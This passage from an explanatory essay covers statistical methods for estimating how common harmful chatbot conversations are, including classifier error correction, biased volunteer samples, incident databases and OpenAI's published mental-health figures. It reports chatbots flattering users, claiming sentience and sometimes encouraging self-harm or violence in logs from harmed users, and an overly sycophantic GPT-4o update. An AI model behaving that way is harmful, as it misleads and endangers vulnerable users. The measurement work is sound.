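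Published intervals can become very wide once they include uncertainty about the error rates. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested 17 language models for authoritarian tendencies. In one part of the test, the models responded freely to statements from psychological questionnaires, and three other language models judged whether each response agreed with the authoritarian position. A response counted as authoritarian only if all three judges classified it that way. After correction, the estimated rate for the model Grok 4.1 Fast was 52.4%, with a 95% interval from 34.4% to 100%. The intervals for two other models also reached 100%. Requiring unanimity probably lowered the judges' combined recall. The correction divides by recall minus the false positive rate, so low recall magnifies every other uncertainty.

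### Error rates that do not carry over

The correction also assumes that the classifier makes mistakes at the same rates in the population as in the validation set. If next week's users wrote in a way that raised the false positive rate from 1.9% to 2.0%, with no change in harm, the classifier would flag about 970 more harmless conversations. A company that still used the old error rates would report about 2,900 harmful conversations instead of 1,450.

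A change in how people write can shift the rate much further than that. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared language models with crowd workers on 1.25 million comments posted under news articles. Among comments that the crowd called non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged as toxic 12.1% of those without the word "you" or a related form, but 50.9% of those with four or more. A single crowd worker flagged 5.9% and 10.0%, respectively. Haiku called the reply "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not when "they" replaced "you". All seven language models showed the same bias to some degree.

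On a sample of these comments, Haiku flagged 65% of the toxic ones, 18.8% of the others and 22.3% overall. Correcting for these error rates turns 22.3% into 7.6%, almost the same as the crowd's 7.5%. But suppose an analyst applied the same rates to a different forum, where 7.5% of comments are also toxic and Haiku's recall is the same. The corrected prevalence would be about −6% if no comment there contained "you", and 72% if every comment contained it at least four times.

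Comparisons within one population can also be wrong. Replies deep in a discussion address someone more often than opening comments do, so Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while the crowd's labels showed it falling by 0.12 points. The standard correction increased the error, giving a rise of 2.02 points, because it subtracts the same false positive rate at every level and then divides the remainder, including the false trend, by 0.46.

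High overall agreement with human labels does not rule out such errors. When Yue and Vance had Haiku and Google's Gemma each flag as many comments as the crowd did, Haiku's ratings agreed with the crowd's better than Gemma's did. But Haiku's ratings still showed a rise, while Gemma's showed a fall, as the crowd's did.

It is also hard to predict where a bias will appear. In conversations between people and chatbots, where the speakers constantly address each other, the word "you" did not make Haiku more likely to flag a harmless turn. Error rates measured on news comments would therefore be a poor guide to error rates on chatbot logs.

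Pinterest draws its validation set by the same random procedure as the main sample and weights it in the same way, so the error rates describe the content that people viewed that day, even if widely viewed items are harder to judge. The company also has to recheck the error rates whenever it changes the labelling model. In one policy area, Dobi and colleagues found that the false positive rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro was six percentage points higher than that of GPT-5.4 on the same expert-labelled test set. A difference that large on ordinary content would add almost six points to the measured prevalence.

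### Adding back the average disagreement

If experts label a random subsample of the population itself, the company does not need separate estimates of recall and the false positive rate. The classifier labels every conversation, experts label the subsample, and the analyst corrects the classifier's total by the average disagreement between them:

estimated total = Σ cᵢ (all units) + (N/n) × Σ (yᵢ − cᵢ) (sampled units)

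Here cᵢ is the classifier's label for unit i, yᵢ is the experts' label, N is the population size and n is the number of units that experts label. Survey statisticians call this the difference estimator. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the same idea to machine-learning predictions and extends it to other statistics. Both methods are model-assisted, which means the estimate is right on average even if the classifier is biased, because experts label a random sample.

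Suppose experts label a random sample of 10,000 conversations, of which the classifier flagged 200. They judge 190 of the flagged conversations harmless and four of the unflagged ones harmful. The classifier therefore overcounts by 186 (190 minus 4) in the sample, which corresponds to 18,600 in the population. Subtracting this from the 20,000 flags in the population leaves an estimated 1,400 harmful conversations.

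The estimate is unbiased but imprecise. The number of false positives in the sample typically varies by about 14 from one random draw to the next, and each one changes the estimate by 100. The standard error is about 1,380, compared with about 380 if the company had ignored the classifier's labels. For a rare harm, counting every flag in full improves the estimate only if more than half of the flags are correct, and in this example 5% are.

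The analyst can reduce the damage by giving the flags less weight. With a weight w,

estimated total = w × Σ cᵢ (all units) + (N/n) × Σ (yᵢ − w × cᵢ) (sampled units)

A weight of 0 ignores the classifier, and a weight of 1 gives the original formula. The best weight equals the prevalence among flagged conversations minus the prevalence among unflagged ones, here 5% − 0.046%, or about 0.05. PPI++, a version of prediction-powered inference, estimates this weight from the data. With the best weight, the standard error is about 374, the same improvement as adding only about 340 expert labels.

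For rare harms, the best weight reduces the variance by a share roughly equal to precision times recall. With a precision of 5% and a recall of 69%, the reduction is about 3%. At that precision, even a classifier that missed nothing could reduce the variance by at most 5%. With a precision of 50% and a recall of 90%, the reduction would be about 45%, and the standard error would drop to around 280.

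The same weak classifier is much more useful for choosing which conversations experts read. The best stratified sample had a standard error of about 254. A simple random sample contains only about 200 flagged conversations, too few to distinguish a classifier precision of 4% from one of 6%, and this uncertainty contributes about 95,000 to a variance of 140,000. Reading 1,719 flagged conversations reduces that contribution to 11,000. The experts then read fewer unflagged conversations, but this only raises the rest of the variance from 45,000 to 53,000. Adjusting the weight cannot produce the same reduction because it gives the experts no additional flagged conversations to read.

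Analysts can use both methods at once. Design-based supervised learning gives every unit a corrected label:

corrected label = cᵢ + Iᵢ × (yᵢ − cᵢ) / πᵢ

As before, πᵢ is the chance that unit i enters the expert sample, and Iᵢ is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. On average over possible samples, each corrected label equals the experts' label, so the sum of the corrected labels is an unbiased estimate of the total. An analyst can also use the corrected labels in a regression, for example to study whether harm increases with conversation length.

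Yue and Vance compared several such methods in simulated audits of trends like the link between toxicity and reply depth. When the human-labelled comments came from a uniform random sample, the 95% intervals were sometimes much too narrow. In the worst combination of data, classifier and statistic, the PPI++ intervals contained the true value in only 55% of audits, and the intervals from design-based supervised learning did so in 79%. A few comments in small discussions strongly affected some of the trends, and small uniform samples rarely included them.

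Yue and Vance's own method, Threadsafe, uses the classifier's scores to choose which comments people label. Its intervals were reliable with 250 or more labels. With 1,000 to 8,000 labels, they were about 25% narrower than those from design-based supervised learning. The tests concerned trends, so the exact gain may not apply to population totals, but it arises for the same reason as in the stratified sample.

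### How much corrections change published figures

*High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (Pournaki and Olbrich, 2026) uses prediction-powered inference on 17.7 million German tweets. A language model labelled all of them for rhetoric that demeans opponents or treats them as enemies, and the researchers labelled a random sample of 1,000 themselves.

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, used a small language model to look for signs of four problems in 2,977 incident logs from a British police force. Human reviewers checked 250 passages. The researchers then estimated how often each of the model's labels should have been a different one, and ran 10,000 simulations that relabelled the whole collection at those rates.

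| | Classifier | Corrected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets with antagonizing rhetoric | 34.2% | 32.7% | 30.2% to 35.3% |
| – from right-leaning accounts | 46.2% | 48.8% | 44.2% to 53.4% |
| – from politically unassigned accounts | 26.8% | 18.9% | 14.4% to 23.3% |
| Police incidents with signs of mental ill health | 29.4% | 22.9% | 19.4% to 26.7% |
| – of alcohol dependence | 11.9% | 8.2% | 6.3% to 10.3% |
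| – of substance misuse | 12.8% | 5.0% | 3.7% to 6.5% |
| – of homelessness | 9.7% | 2.9% | 2.1% to 4.0% |

Homelessness, the rarest problem in the police data, needed the largest relative correction. Its figure fell by 70%, while the figure for mental ill health fell by 22%. The model had treated any mention of a hotel or hospital stay as a possible sign of homelessness.

For the tweets, the overall correction is small because errors in different groups partly cancel. The model's estimate of antagonizing rhetoric was 7.9 points too high among unassigned accounts and 2.6 points too low among right-leaning ones. Pournaki and Olbrich could correct each group separately because they had random human-labelled tweets from each.

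For their monthly figures, they instead applied the average error over the whole period to every month, which assumes that the model's errors did not change over time. They report a rise from 28% to 37% between two ten-month periods a year apart. Since the model's error differed by more than ten points between groups of accounts, a change in who was tweeting or what they tweeted about could have caused part of that rise.

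Most of the uncertainty comes from the 1,000 human labels. An interval that treated the model's labels as correct would have extended about 0.02 points on either side, which is over a hundred times too narrow. The human labels alone would have given an interval of about 2.9 points on either side. Adding the model's 17.7 million labels reduced this to 2.5, roughly what another 300 human labels would have done. The model was more useful for classifying tweets by topic and target than for estimating the overall share.

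The police correction uses a less suitable sample. Relins and Birks drew passages at random from each of the model's label categories and reviewed every passage for all four problems. Reviewers found that the model had missed signs of mental ill health in 5 of the 131 passages where it had reported none. But at least 91 of those 131 were in the sample because the model had labelled them as showing, or possibly showing, another problem. If mental ill health is more common in such passages than in ordinary ones, the corrected 22.9% is too high. Weighting each passage according to its chance of selection would address this.

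### Without trusted labels

Existing records are often a poor substitute for expert labels. Police control rooms had marked 358 of the incidents as involving mental ill health, but the language model detected no sign of it in the text of 121. It detected strong evidence in another 220 incidents that the control rooms had not marked. Relins and Birks did not treat the marks as correct, partly because staff applied them inconsistently under pressure.

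A company might instead have several language models classify each conversation and compare their answers. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that the models' answers alone cannot narrow the range of possible prevalence. Any prevalence from 0% to 100% fits the data perfectly if the answers are unrelated to whether a conversation is harmful. Without further assumptions, a method that always reports a valid 95% interval must return that entire range at least 90% of the time.

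Assuming that harmful conversations get at least as many flags as harmless ones does not help, because the two could still get equally many. Older methods for combining several raters avoid the problem by assuming that the raters make their mistakes independently. Chen and colleagues reject this assumption for language models, which share training data and methods and so can make the same mistakes. For example, ten models might all misread the same joke as a threat.

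The analyst can get bounds by assuming some minimum level of accuracy:

lowest prevalence = (flagged share − highest false positive rate) ÷ (1 − highest false positive rate)

highest prevalence = flagged share ÷ lowest recall

If the company knows only that its classifier's recall is at least 69% and its false positive rate is at most 1.9%, the number of harmful conversations could be anywhere from about 1,000 to 29,000. The range is wide because the false positive rate could be much lower than 1.9%, in which case most of the 20,000 flags would be correct. If the upper limit on the false positive rate were 2%, the lower bound on harmful conversations would be zero.

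Another bound uses the precision of the flags. If at least 5% of flagged conversations are harmful, the total is at least 1,000. If at least 99.9% of unflagged conversations are harmless, the total is at most 20,980, even if every flag is correct.

Using several models can narrow such ranges if the analyst knows each one's accuracy and records which model gave which answer. In a toxicity example with three models, this roughly halved the width of the range compared with only counting positive answers. But the accuracy figures must come from outside the data, usually from expert labels on other material, and the analyst must assume that they hold for the new material too, although only as a limit on the error rates and not as exact values.

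### When experts disagree about the right label

Every correction treats the experts' labels as the truth, so it reproduces any mistakes in them, and often it is unclear whether a label is a mistake. Pournaki and Olbrich disagreed about 256 of the 1,000 tweets before they agreed on labels through discussion. The mental health specialists who reviewed ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI disagreed at a similar rate. Pournaki and Olbrich's interval of 2.5 points on either side is the range they would probably have landed in if they had labelled all the tweets together, and it doesn't account for how much the figure would change with two other researchers.

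People also disagree when a question has a definite answer. Liu, Wang and Shi (2026), in *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government*, asked three assistants to listen to clips from city council meetings and decide whether each speaker was an official or a member of the public. Agreement ranged from 0.525 to 0.868 across rounds of labelling, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the researchers excluded another round because agreement was too low. Excluding material that people disagree about can make a classifier's error rates look lower than they would be across the whole collection.

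A majority vote corrects careless mistakes. If three reviewers each independently wrongly flag one harmless conversation in a thousand, a majority will wrongly flag only about three in a million. A vote helps less when a conversation is ambiguous, because the reviewers' mistakes are then not independent. At Pinterest, a majority of three reviewers still scored 2.7 to 3.4 points higher than a single reviewer in two policy areas on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Dobi and colleagues also report that most of the labelling model's false positives are borderline cases, so the total depends on where the policy sets the boundary.

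The information reviewers see can matter more than who they are. Yue and Vance report that crowd workers who judged about 9,900 of the news replies in isolation called 7.2% toxic, while other workers who could also see the comment being answered called only 1.2% toxic. The first procedure would give an estimate of the number of toxic replies six times as high as the second, and both estimates could have narrow margins of error.

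An analyst can show this dependence by publishing totals for several definitions. Suppose five experts judged every conversation on the invented service. All five might agree that 600 conversations were harmful, while at least three might call 1,450 harmful and at least one might call 3,450 harmful. The estimators in this section work for any of these definitions, or for the average share of experts who consider a conversation harmful. A larger sample would make each total more precise, but it would not narrow the gap between 600 and 3,450.

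## Samples that nobody drew at random

Researchers outside the AI companies can rarely draw a random sample of conversations, because the companies hold the logs. These researchers instead use chat logs that users volunteered, public collections of conversations, incident reports, or whatever they can gather from a public platform, as in the counts of sexualized images made by Grok. Users, journalists and victims chose what entered these samples, and their choices may have depended on whether harm occurred.

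### What a small correlation costs

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of a simple average from any sample, random or not:

estimated prevalence − true prevalence = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that the sample includes, and σ is the standard deviation of the property, which equals √(p(1 − p)) when the prevalence is p. The correlation between being in the sample and being harmful, across the whole population, is ρ. It is positive when harmful conversations are more likely than others to enter the sample.

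To prove the formula, let R be 1 for an included conversation and 0 for any other, and let y be 1 for a harmful conversation and 0 for any other. The prevalence in the sample is the population average of R × y, divided by f. Subtracting the true prevalence leaves the covariance of R and y, divided by f. A covariance equals the correlation times both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), which gives the formula. This is an algebraic identity, so it holds however the sample came about, provided the labels are correct.

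Meng's version of the effective sample size counts bias as well as chance variation:

effective sample size ≈ f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ²

Suppose users volunteer one million of a chatbot's billion conversations, and ρ is 0.005. Then f is 0.001, and the effective sample size is 0.001/0.999 × 40,000, so the million conversations are worth no more than about 40 drawn at random.

Correlations of this size occur in practice. Meng found a ρ of about −0.005 for reported support for Donald Trump in a large survey before the 2016 US election. At that value, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would give an estimate as accurate as one from a random sample of about 400.

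Random selection keeps ρ far smaller. In a simple random sample it is typically about 1/√N, where N is the population size, or 0.00003 for a billion conversations. There is no reason to expect a correlation that comes from people's own choices to shrink as the population grows. In the example, the error is 158 times the standard error of a random sample of a million. A conventional confidence interval would be very narrow and would miss the true value, which Meng calls the big data paradox. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that the effective sample size does not account for any selection bias that remains after weighting, so the effective sample size that Pinterest monitors would not reveal this problem.

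For a rare harm, a correlation of 0.005 implies strong selection. If 0.145% of the billion conversations are harmful, the formula gives an error of 0.60 percentage points, so the volunteered conversations would show a prevalence of 0.75%. For that to happen, users would have to share harmful conversations about five times as often as harmless ones. For a property that half of all conversations have, the same correlation corresponds to a ratio of only 1.4.

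Underreporting gives much smaller correlations. If users shared no harmful conversations, ρ would be −0.0012 and the effective sample size would be about 690. Meng warns that f and the prevalence limit the values ρ can take, so a value that looks tiny may be the most extreme one possible. For rare harms, the ratio of the rate at which people share harmful conversations to the rate at which they share harmless ones is easier to work with than ρ.

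### Public collections of conversations

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) presents a million conversations that users shared in return for free ChatGPT access. It reports that they contain more varied prompts, and a wider range of potentially toxic uses, than other public collections. That makes the dataset useful for finding out what kinds of failure occur, or for comparing how several models respond to the same prompts. But nobody knows how its contributors differ from ordinary users. Some may leave out private troubles because they expect researchers to read their conversations, and some may have unusual reasons for wanting free access without an account in their own name. The collection could therefore understate some harms and overstate others.

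A random sample from a collection represents only that collection. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) starts from WildChat's 478,498 English transcripts and drops those in which the AI refused immediately and those tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable. The researchers then drew 100,000 of the rest at random. A margin of error calculated from this sample applies to the remaining English transcripts, but not to ChatGPT's users. The exclusions make sense for a study of ordinary failures, but a total of all harmful conversations would need to include the explicit and adversarial ones.

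Selection into a collection can also change over time. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses a later, larger version of WildChat alongside logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. One step in cleaning the WildChat data removed 3,099 internet addresses that accounted for 677,000 conversations, an average of 218 each. Daily conversations still spiked hugely late in the period, so the researchers used only data from before September 2024 to avoid most of this "non-conversational activity". They could link conversations only through scrambled internet addresses, and treat their results about individual users with caution. An analyst estimating the share of users affected by a harm would have the same difficulty.

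### Logs from people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from only 19 users. Some users answered a survey that asked for volunteers who felt a chatbot had harmed them. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI, and journalists referred a few. The researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions.

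A language model labelled every message for 28 kinds of behaviour. It found delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages and attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. Sycophancy, which covers flattery and uncritical agreement, appeared in more than 70% of chatbot messages according to one passage of the paper and more than 80% according to another. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message that expressed romantic interest as after other messages. Such messages may prolong conversations, or they may be more common among users who are already deeply involved.

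The researchers confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. After 82 messages about violence towards others, it discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases. The paper gives two figures, 33.3% and 17%, for how often the chatbot encouraged violence. The counts of 69 and 82 may be too low, since the researchers checked by hand only the messages that the language model had flagged.

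These results describe a pattern in conversations that went badly. They cannot be used to estimate how common such conversations are, because users without delusions had no chance of entering the sample. The same 19 logs could come from 19,000 affected users, if one in 1,000 came forward with a usable log, or from 1.9 million, if one in 100,000 did.

The study also has no comparison group. Chatbots may flatter unharmed users just as often. Moore and colleagues say that several of the behaviours they labelled also occur in ordinary conversations, and they do not offer their list as a way to tell delusional conversations from others.

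The large number of messages adds little precision to the percentages, because messages from the same user resemble each other. With an average of 20,600 messages per user and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be about 2,060. Even if someone had drawn the 19 users at random, their 391,562 messages would give about as much precision as 190 independent messages.

The Human Line Project also collected the 185 accounts analysed in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026). Of these, 95 came from people who said they had been harmed and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Clinicians judged that 102 of the accounts (55.1%) described delusional beliefs. Loss of insight, meaning that people do not recognize their beliefs as delusions, was 37.9 percentage points more common in the second-hand accounts. One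 likely reason is that people who lack insight seldom report their own cases. If a different mix of people had chosen to report, the 55.1% figure would have been different even with the same amount of harm.

In most of the accounts with a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that OpenAI acknowledged in April that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, but they add that growing use could also explain the timing. They call their findings "preliminary signal detection". The accounts can alert clinicians and developers to a possible problem, which others then have to measure.

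### Counts of reported incidents

Public incident databases contain thousands of cases, mostly from the news. Mengesha and Abraham, with their colleagues, both point out that the number of entries mixes three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms recorded

Suppose people hold 10 million conversations with a chatbot in one year, one in 10,000 causes harm, and 1% of those 1,000 harms reach a database, which gains 10 entries. The next year, use doubles and the rate of harm halves, so there are still 1,000 harms. But journalists take more interest, so 3% of the harms reach the database, which gains 30 entries. Knowing the amount of use would solve the denominator problem, but we still wouldn't know what share of harms the database recorded.

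Self-driving cars are a rare case where a news-based count can be checked against official records. Abraham and colleagues compared the AI Incident Database with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing such cars. The database had at most four incidents a month, while the state had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly figures was 0.123, and allowing for delays of up to six months raised it only to 0.199. When the researchers used each series to classify the months into phases such as "rapid expansion", the two classifications agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Some of the mismatch may be noise, since monthly counts between zero and four vary a lot by chance, and the database also included some incidents outside California. But anyone with only the news-based series would have missed most of the changes in the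 state's records.

The gap is far larger for chatbots and self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched a second database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about the problem in general, three individual cases remained. Yet they calculated from OpenAI's percentages and estimates of chatbot use that chatbots had encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in about 4 million US conversations that year. The estimate counts bad responses, most of which nobody outside the conversation sees, while the news covers deaths and lawsuits.

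The researchers treat recorded incidents as a firm lower limit on harm. This is valid only if each entry is a real case that fits the definition. Their software's count of at least 10,014 harms for 2025 comes almost entirely from two entries. One covers OpenAI's statement about users who showed signs of suicidal thoughts, but those users did not necessarily receive a bad response. The other describes chatbot personas that appeared designed to promote harm. Three of the remaining entries describe safety tests in which the testers provoked the responses.

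News coverage also favours certain harms and companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce an event that anyone reports. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that incident databases miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large English-speaking companies.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more trustworthy than totals, because a constant bias cancels out when an analyst compares two years. If a database recorded 1% of harms in both years, twice as many entries would mean twice as much harm. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives reasons to doubt that the share stays constant. Public attention to AI brings in more reports, and journalists may stop covering individual incidents as AI becomes routine.

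### Organised reporting by the public

Laws that require incident reports fill few of these gaps. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU's AI Act does not require authorities to combine or publish the reports they receive. The laws of California and New York cover only a few developers and only the most serious events.

In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose schemes in which anyone affected by a particular AI system can report a bad experience. The organisers would combine the reports over time and decide in advance which patterns call for action. They model these schemes on the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, whose staff investigate when people report a problem after vaccination more often than would be expected without the vaccine. The staff noticed cases of heart muscle inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination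 this way.

Such a scheme could reveal problems that no one thought to test for. When an OpenAI update made GPT-4o sycophantic in April 2025, users complained online and the company withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues point out that this informal process works only for problems that spread on social media. A permanent scheme could also reveal problems that attract less attention.

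Tying reports to one system also makes it easier to find a denominator. Suppose a chatbot's old version draws 5 reports per million conversations and its new version draws 20. Most people never report harm, so the reports alone cannot give the true rate or the total. But if users of both versions are equally likely to report a harm, the new version causes harm four times as often. Publicity about the new version could make its users more likely to report, so the organisers would need to investigate before drawing a conclusion.

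### Estimating unreported cases from two lists

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate how many cases are on neither. Biologists developed it to count animals, such as fish in a lake, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how many patients are missing from a disease registry.

Suppose a news database contains 60 incidents, a public reporting scheme contains 40, and 12 are on both lists. The scheme caught 12 of the 60 incidents in the news, or 20%. If it also caught 20% of all the others, its 40 incidents are a fifth of the total:

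estimated total = 60 × 40 ÷ 12 = 200

| | In the scheme | Not in the scheme | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the news | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Not in the news | 28 | 112 (estimated) | 140 |
| Sum | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The two lists contain 88 different incidents, so an estimated 112 are on neither.

This calculation assumes that the lists are independent, so that an incident in the news is as likely as any other to be in the scheme. That is usually wrong, because severe incidents attract both journalists and reports. Suppose there are 500 incidents, 100 severe and 400 mild. The news covers 50 severe and 10 mild ones, and the scheme receives 24 severe and 16 mild ones. If the lists are independent within each group, they will share about 12 severe incidents and probably no mild ones. The analyst sees the same 60, 40 and 12 as before and again estimates 200 incidents instead of 500.

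Estimating the two groups separately gives the right answer for the severe incidents, 50 × 24 ÷ 12, or 100. The mild incidents have no overlap to divide by, so we can't put an upper limit on their number from these data.

The lists must also cover the same kinds of incident, and the analyst must recognize when two entries describe the same incident. If the analyst missed three of the 12 matches, the estimate would rise from 200 to 267. Some newer methods relax these requirements but make further assumptions. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) deals with disease records that contain diagnostic errors. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) estimates total deaths by combining several reporting systems and modeling both the number of incidents and the number of deaths per incident.

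No published study appears to have used capture-recapture on AI incidents. Abraham and colleagues compared monthly counts from two sources, and Mengesha and colleagues searched two databases, but neither team used the incidents found in both to estimate how many were missing.

The existing lists are poorly suited to the method. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both depend on the news, so an incident in one is more likely to be in the other, and the estimate would probably be too low. Databases also differ in scope. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found 657 incidents in the AI Incident Database in May 2024 and 905 in another public collection, AIAAIC, which also includes "controversies" about AI. An incident eligible for only one of them can never appear in both, which would make the estimate too high. The two studies of delusions could not serve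 as independent lists either, because the Human Line Project supplied cases to both.

### Corrections and what they assume

Reweighting volunteered conversations to known group sizes works only if the sample includes conversations from every group and, within each group, whether users share a conversation is unrelated to its harm. Suppose a classifier flags 2% of the billion conversations but 10% of the million that users volunteered, and that the harm rates in the population are the usual 5% for flagged conversations and 0.046% for the rest. If users in each group are equally likely to share harmful and harmless conversations, reweighting to the true 2% gives the correct total of 1.45 million. If they are twice as likely to share harmful ones, reweighting gives about 2.8 million. The volunteered conversations can't be used to tell which case holds.

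A selection model describes how harm affects who volunteers. It usually needs a variable that changes people's willingness to share without changing how much harm they experience. For example, a researcher could offer randomly chosen users different payments for their logs. Suppose 1% of users share for a small payment, and 0.75% of their conversations are harmful, while 10% share for a large payment, and 0.40% of their conversations are harmful. The lower rate at the larger payment would suggest that people with harmful conversations are more willing to share.

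To estimate the rate for all users, the researcher has to extend this trend to 100% participation. The estimate is 0.05% if the rate falls by the same number of percentage points with every tenfold increase in participation, and 0.21% if it falls by the same proportion. Both curves fit the two observations exactly, but the second gives a total about four times as high.

An analyst who trusts neither method can report a range of totals for different assumed strengths of selection. Meng suggests a similar approach, using values of ρ from earlier or comparable datasets to judge what is plausible. The table applies this approach to the million volunteered conversations, which had a measured prevalence of 0.75%.

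| Users share harmful conversations | Prevalence | Harmful conversations in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| half as often as harmless ones | 1.48% | 14.8 million |
| equally often | 0.75% | 7.5 million |
| twice as often | 0.37% | 3.7 million |
| five times as often | 0.15% | 1.5 million |
| ten times as often | 0.08% | 0.8 million |

The range is valid only if it contains the true ratio, and the ratio has to come from outside the sample. If the analyst knows only that the ratio is between 0.5 and 10, the highest possible total is almost 20 times the lowest.

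Comparisons over time don't require knowing the ratio, as long as it stays the same. *Big data, big problems* (2021) makes a similar argument for a very large COVID-19 survey that had overestimated vaccination. The survey's designers wanted to detect sudden local changes, and the paper argues that Meng's correlation, ρ, does not measure how well a survey does that. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) calculates ρ for the same survey from the other values in Meng's formula, which requires knowing the true vaccination rate.

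A chatbot company could do the equivalent by comparing volunteered conversations with a random sample of its own logs. A sample of 100,000 from the billion would contain about 145 harmful conversations, enough to estimate the prevalence to within about 16%, ignoring labelling error. Outsiders could then use the ratio of the two harm rates to correct later collections of volunteered logs, if people's reasons for sharing had not changed.

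## Companies' estimates from their own logs

An AI company holds the logs of its own service, so it can pick conversations at random and know each one's chance of selection, instead of relying on volunteers. OpenAI published estimates from its logs in October 2025, and Anthropic did so in January 2026. Of the two, only Anthropic's researchers described their sampling and labelling in detail, but outsiders cannot check either company's labels.

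### What OpenAI published

OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment. It says these figures come from an initial analysis and may change materially as it refines its definitions and methods and as users' behaviour changes. It adds in a footnote that its detection system has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

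OpenAI published no confidence interval, sample size or error rates for these percentages. It did not say whether one flagged message is enough to count a user, or whether it had corrected the percentages for its system's mistakes.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a technical document released the same day, contains none of this information either. It reports how an updated model performed on test conversations. The share of acceptable responses rose from 27.3% to 92.6% on the mental health test and from 50.7% to 97.6% on the emotional reliance test. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly and cautions that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Multiplying the 7.4% failure rate on the mental health test by the number of users with signs of psychosis would therefore not give the number who received a bad response.

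OpenAI also estimated that in real use the update had cut the rate of responses that fell short of its guidelines by 65% to 80%, depending on the topic. But it did not publish the rate before or after the update. A 65% reduction could mean a drop from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, and the number of bad responses would differ tenfold. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, its system card again gave scores on deliberately difficult cases.

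### How 0.07% became 560,000 people

Journalists converted the percentages to numbers of people using the weekly user count that OpenAI's chief executive had recently given, 800 million. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* and Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* both gave figures of 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million each for suicidal planning and emotional attachment.

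This calculation assumes that the 800 million are the same group whose share OpenAI measured. If OpenAI's analysis left out logged-out users and people who opted out of sharing their data, as Chatterji and colleagues' study of ChatGPT did, the calculation also assumes that those users show signs of psychosis at the same rate as the rest. Rounding adds a smaller uncertainty. Any figure between 0.065% and 0.075% rounds to 0.07%, so the total could be anywhere from 520,000 to 600,000 even without other errors.

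Some users show more than one type of risk, so the groups also overlap. Platformer's subheading refers to "millions of people" sending messages that suggest emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. Those two groups add up to 2.4 million, but the total would be 1.2 million if they consisted of the same people. For all three groups, the total could be anywhere from 1.2 million to almost 3 million.

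OpenAI's separate percentages for messages should be multiplied by the number of messages, not the number of users. OpenAI found indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent in 0.05% of messages, which is about nine million messages a week at the July 2025 volume of 18 billion a week. Multiplying 0.05% by 800 million users gives 400,000, which is neither a number of people nor a number of messages.

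### What errors in the flags would do

The usual correction for a classifier's mistakes requires its recall and false positive rate. The table uses invented values for both and assumes that OpenAI's percentages are uncorrected. It shows how many of 800 million users would then be truly affected.

| False positive rate | Psychosis or mania, recall 80% | Psychosis or mania, recall 50% | Suicidal planning, recall 80% |
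|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700,000 | 1,120,000 | 1,500,000 |
| 0.02% | 500,000 | 800,000 | 1,300,000 |
| 0.05% | 200,000 | 320,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.07% | 0 | 0 | 800,000 |

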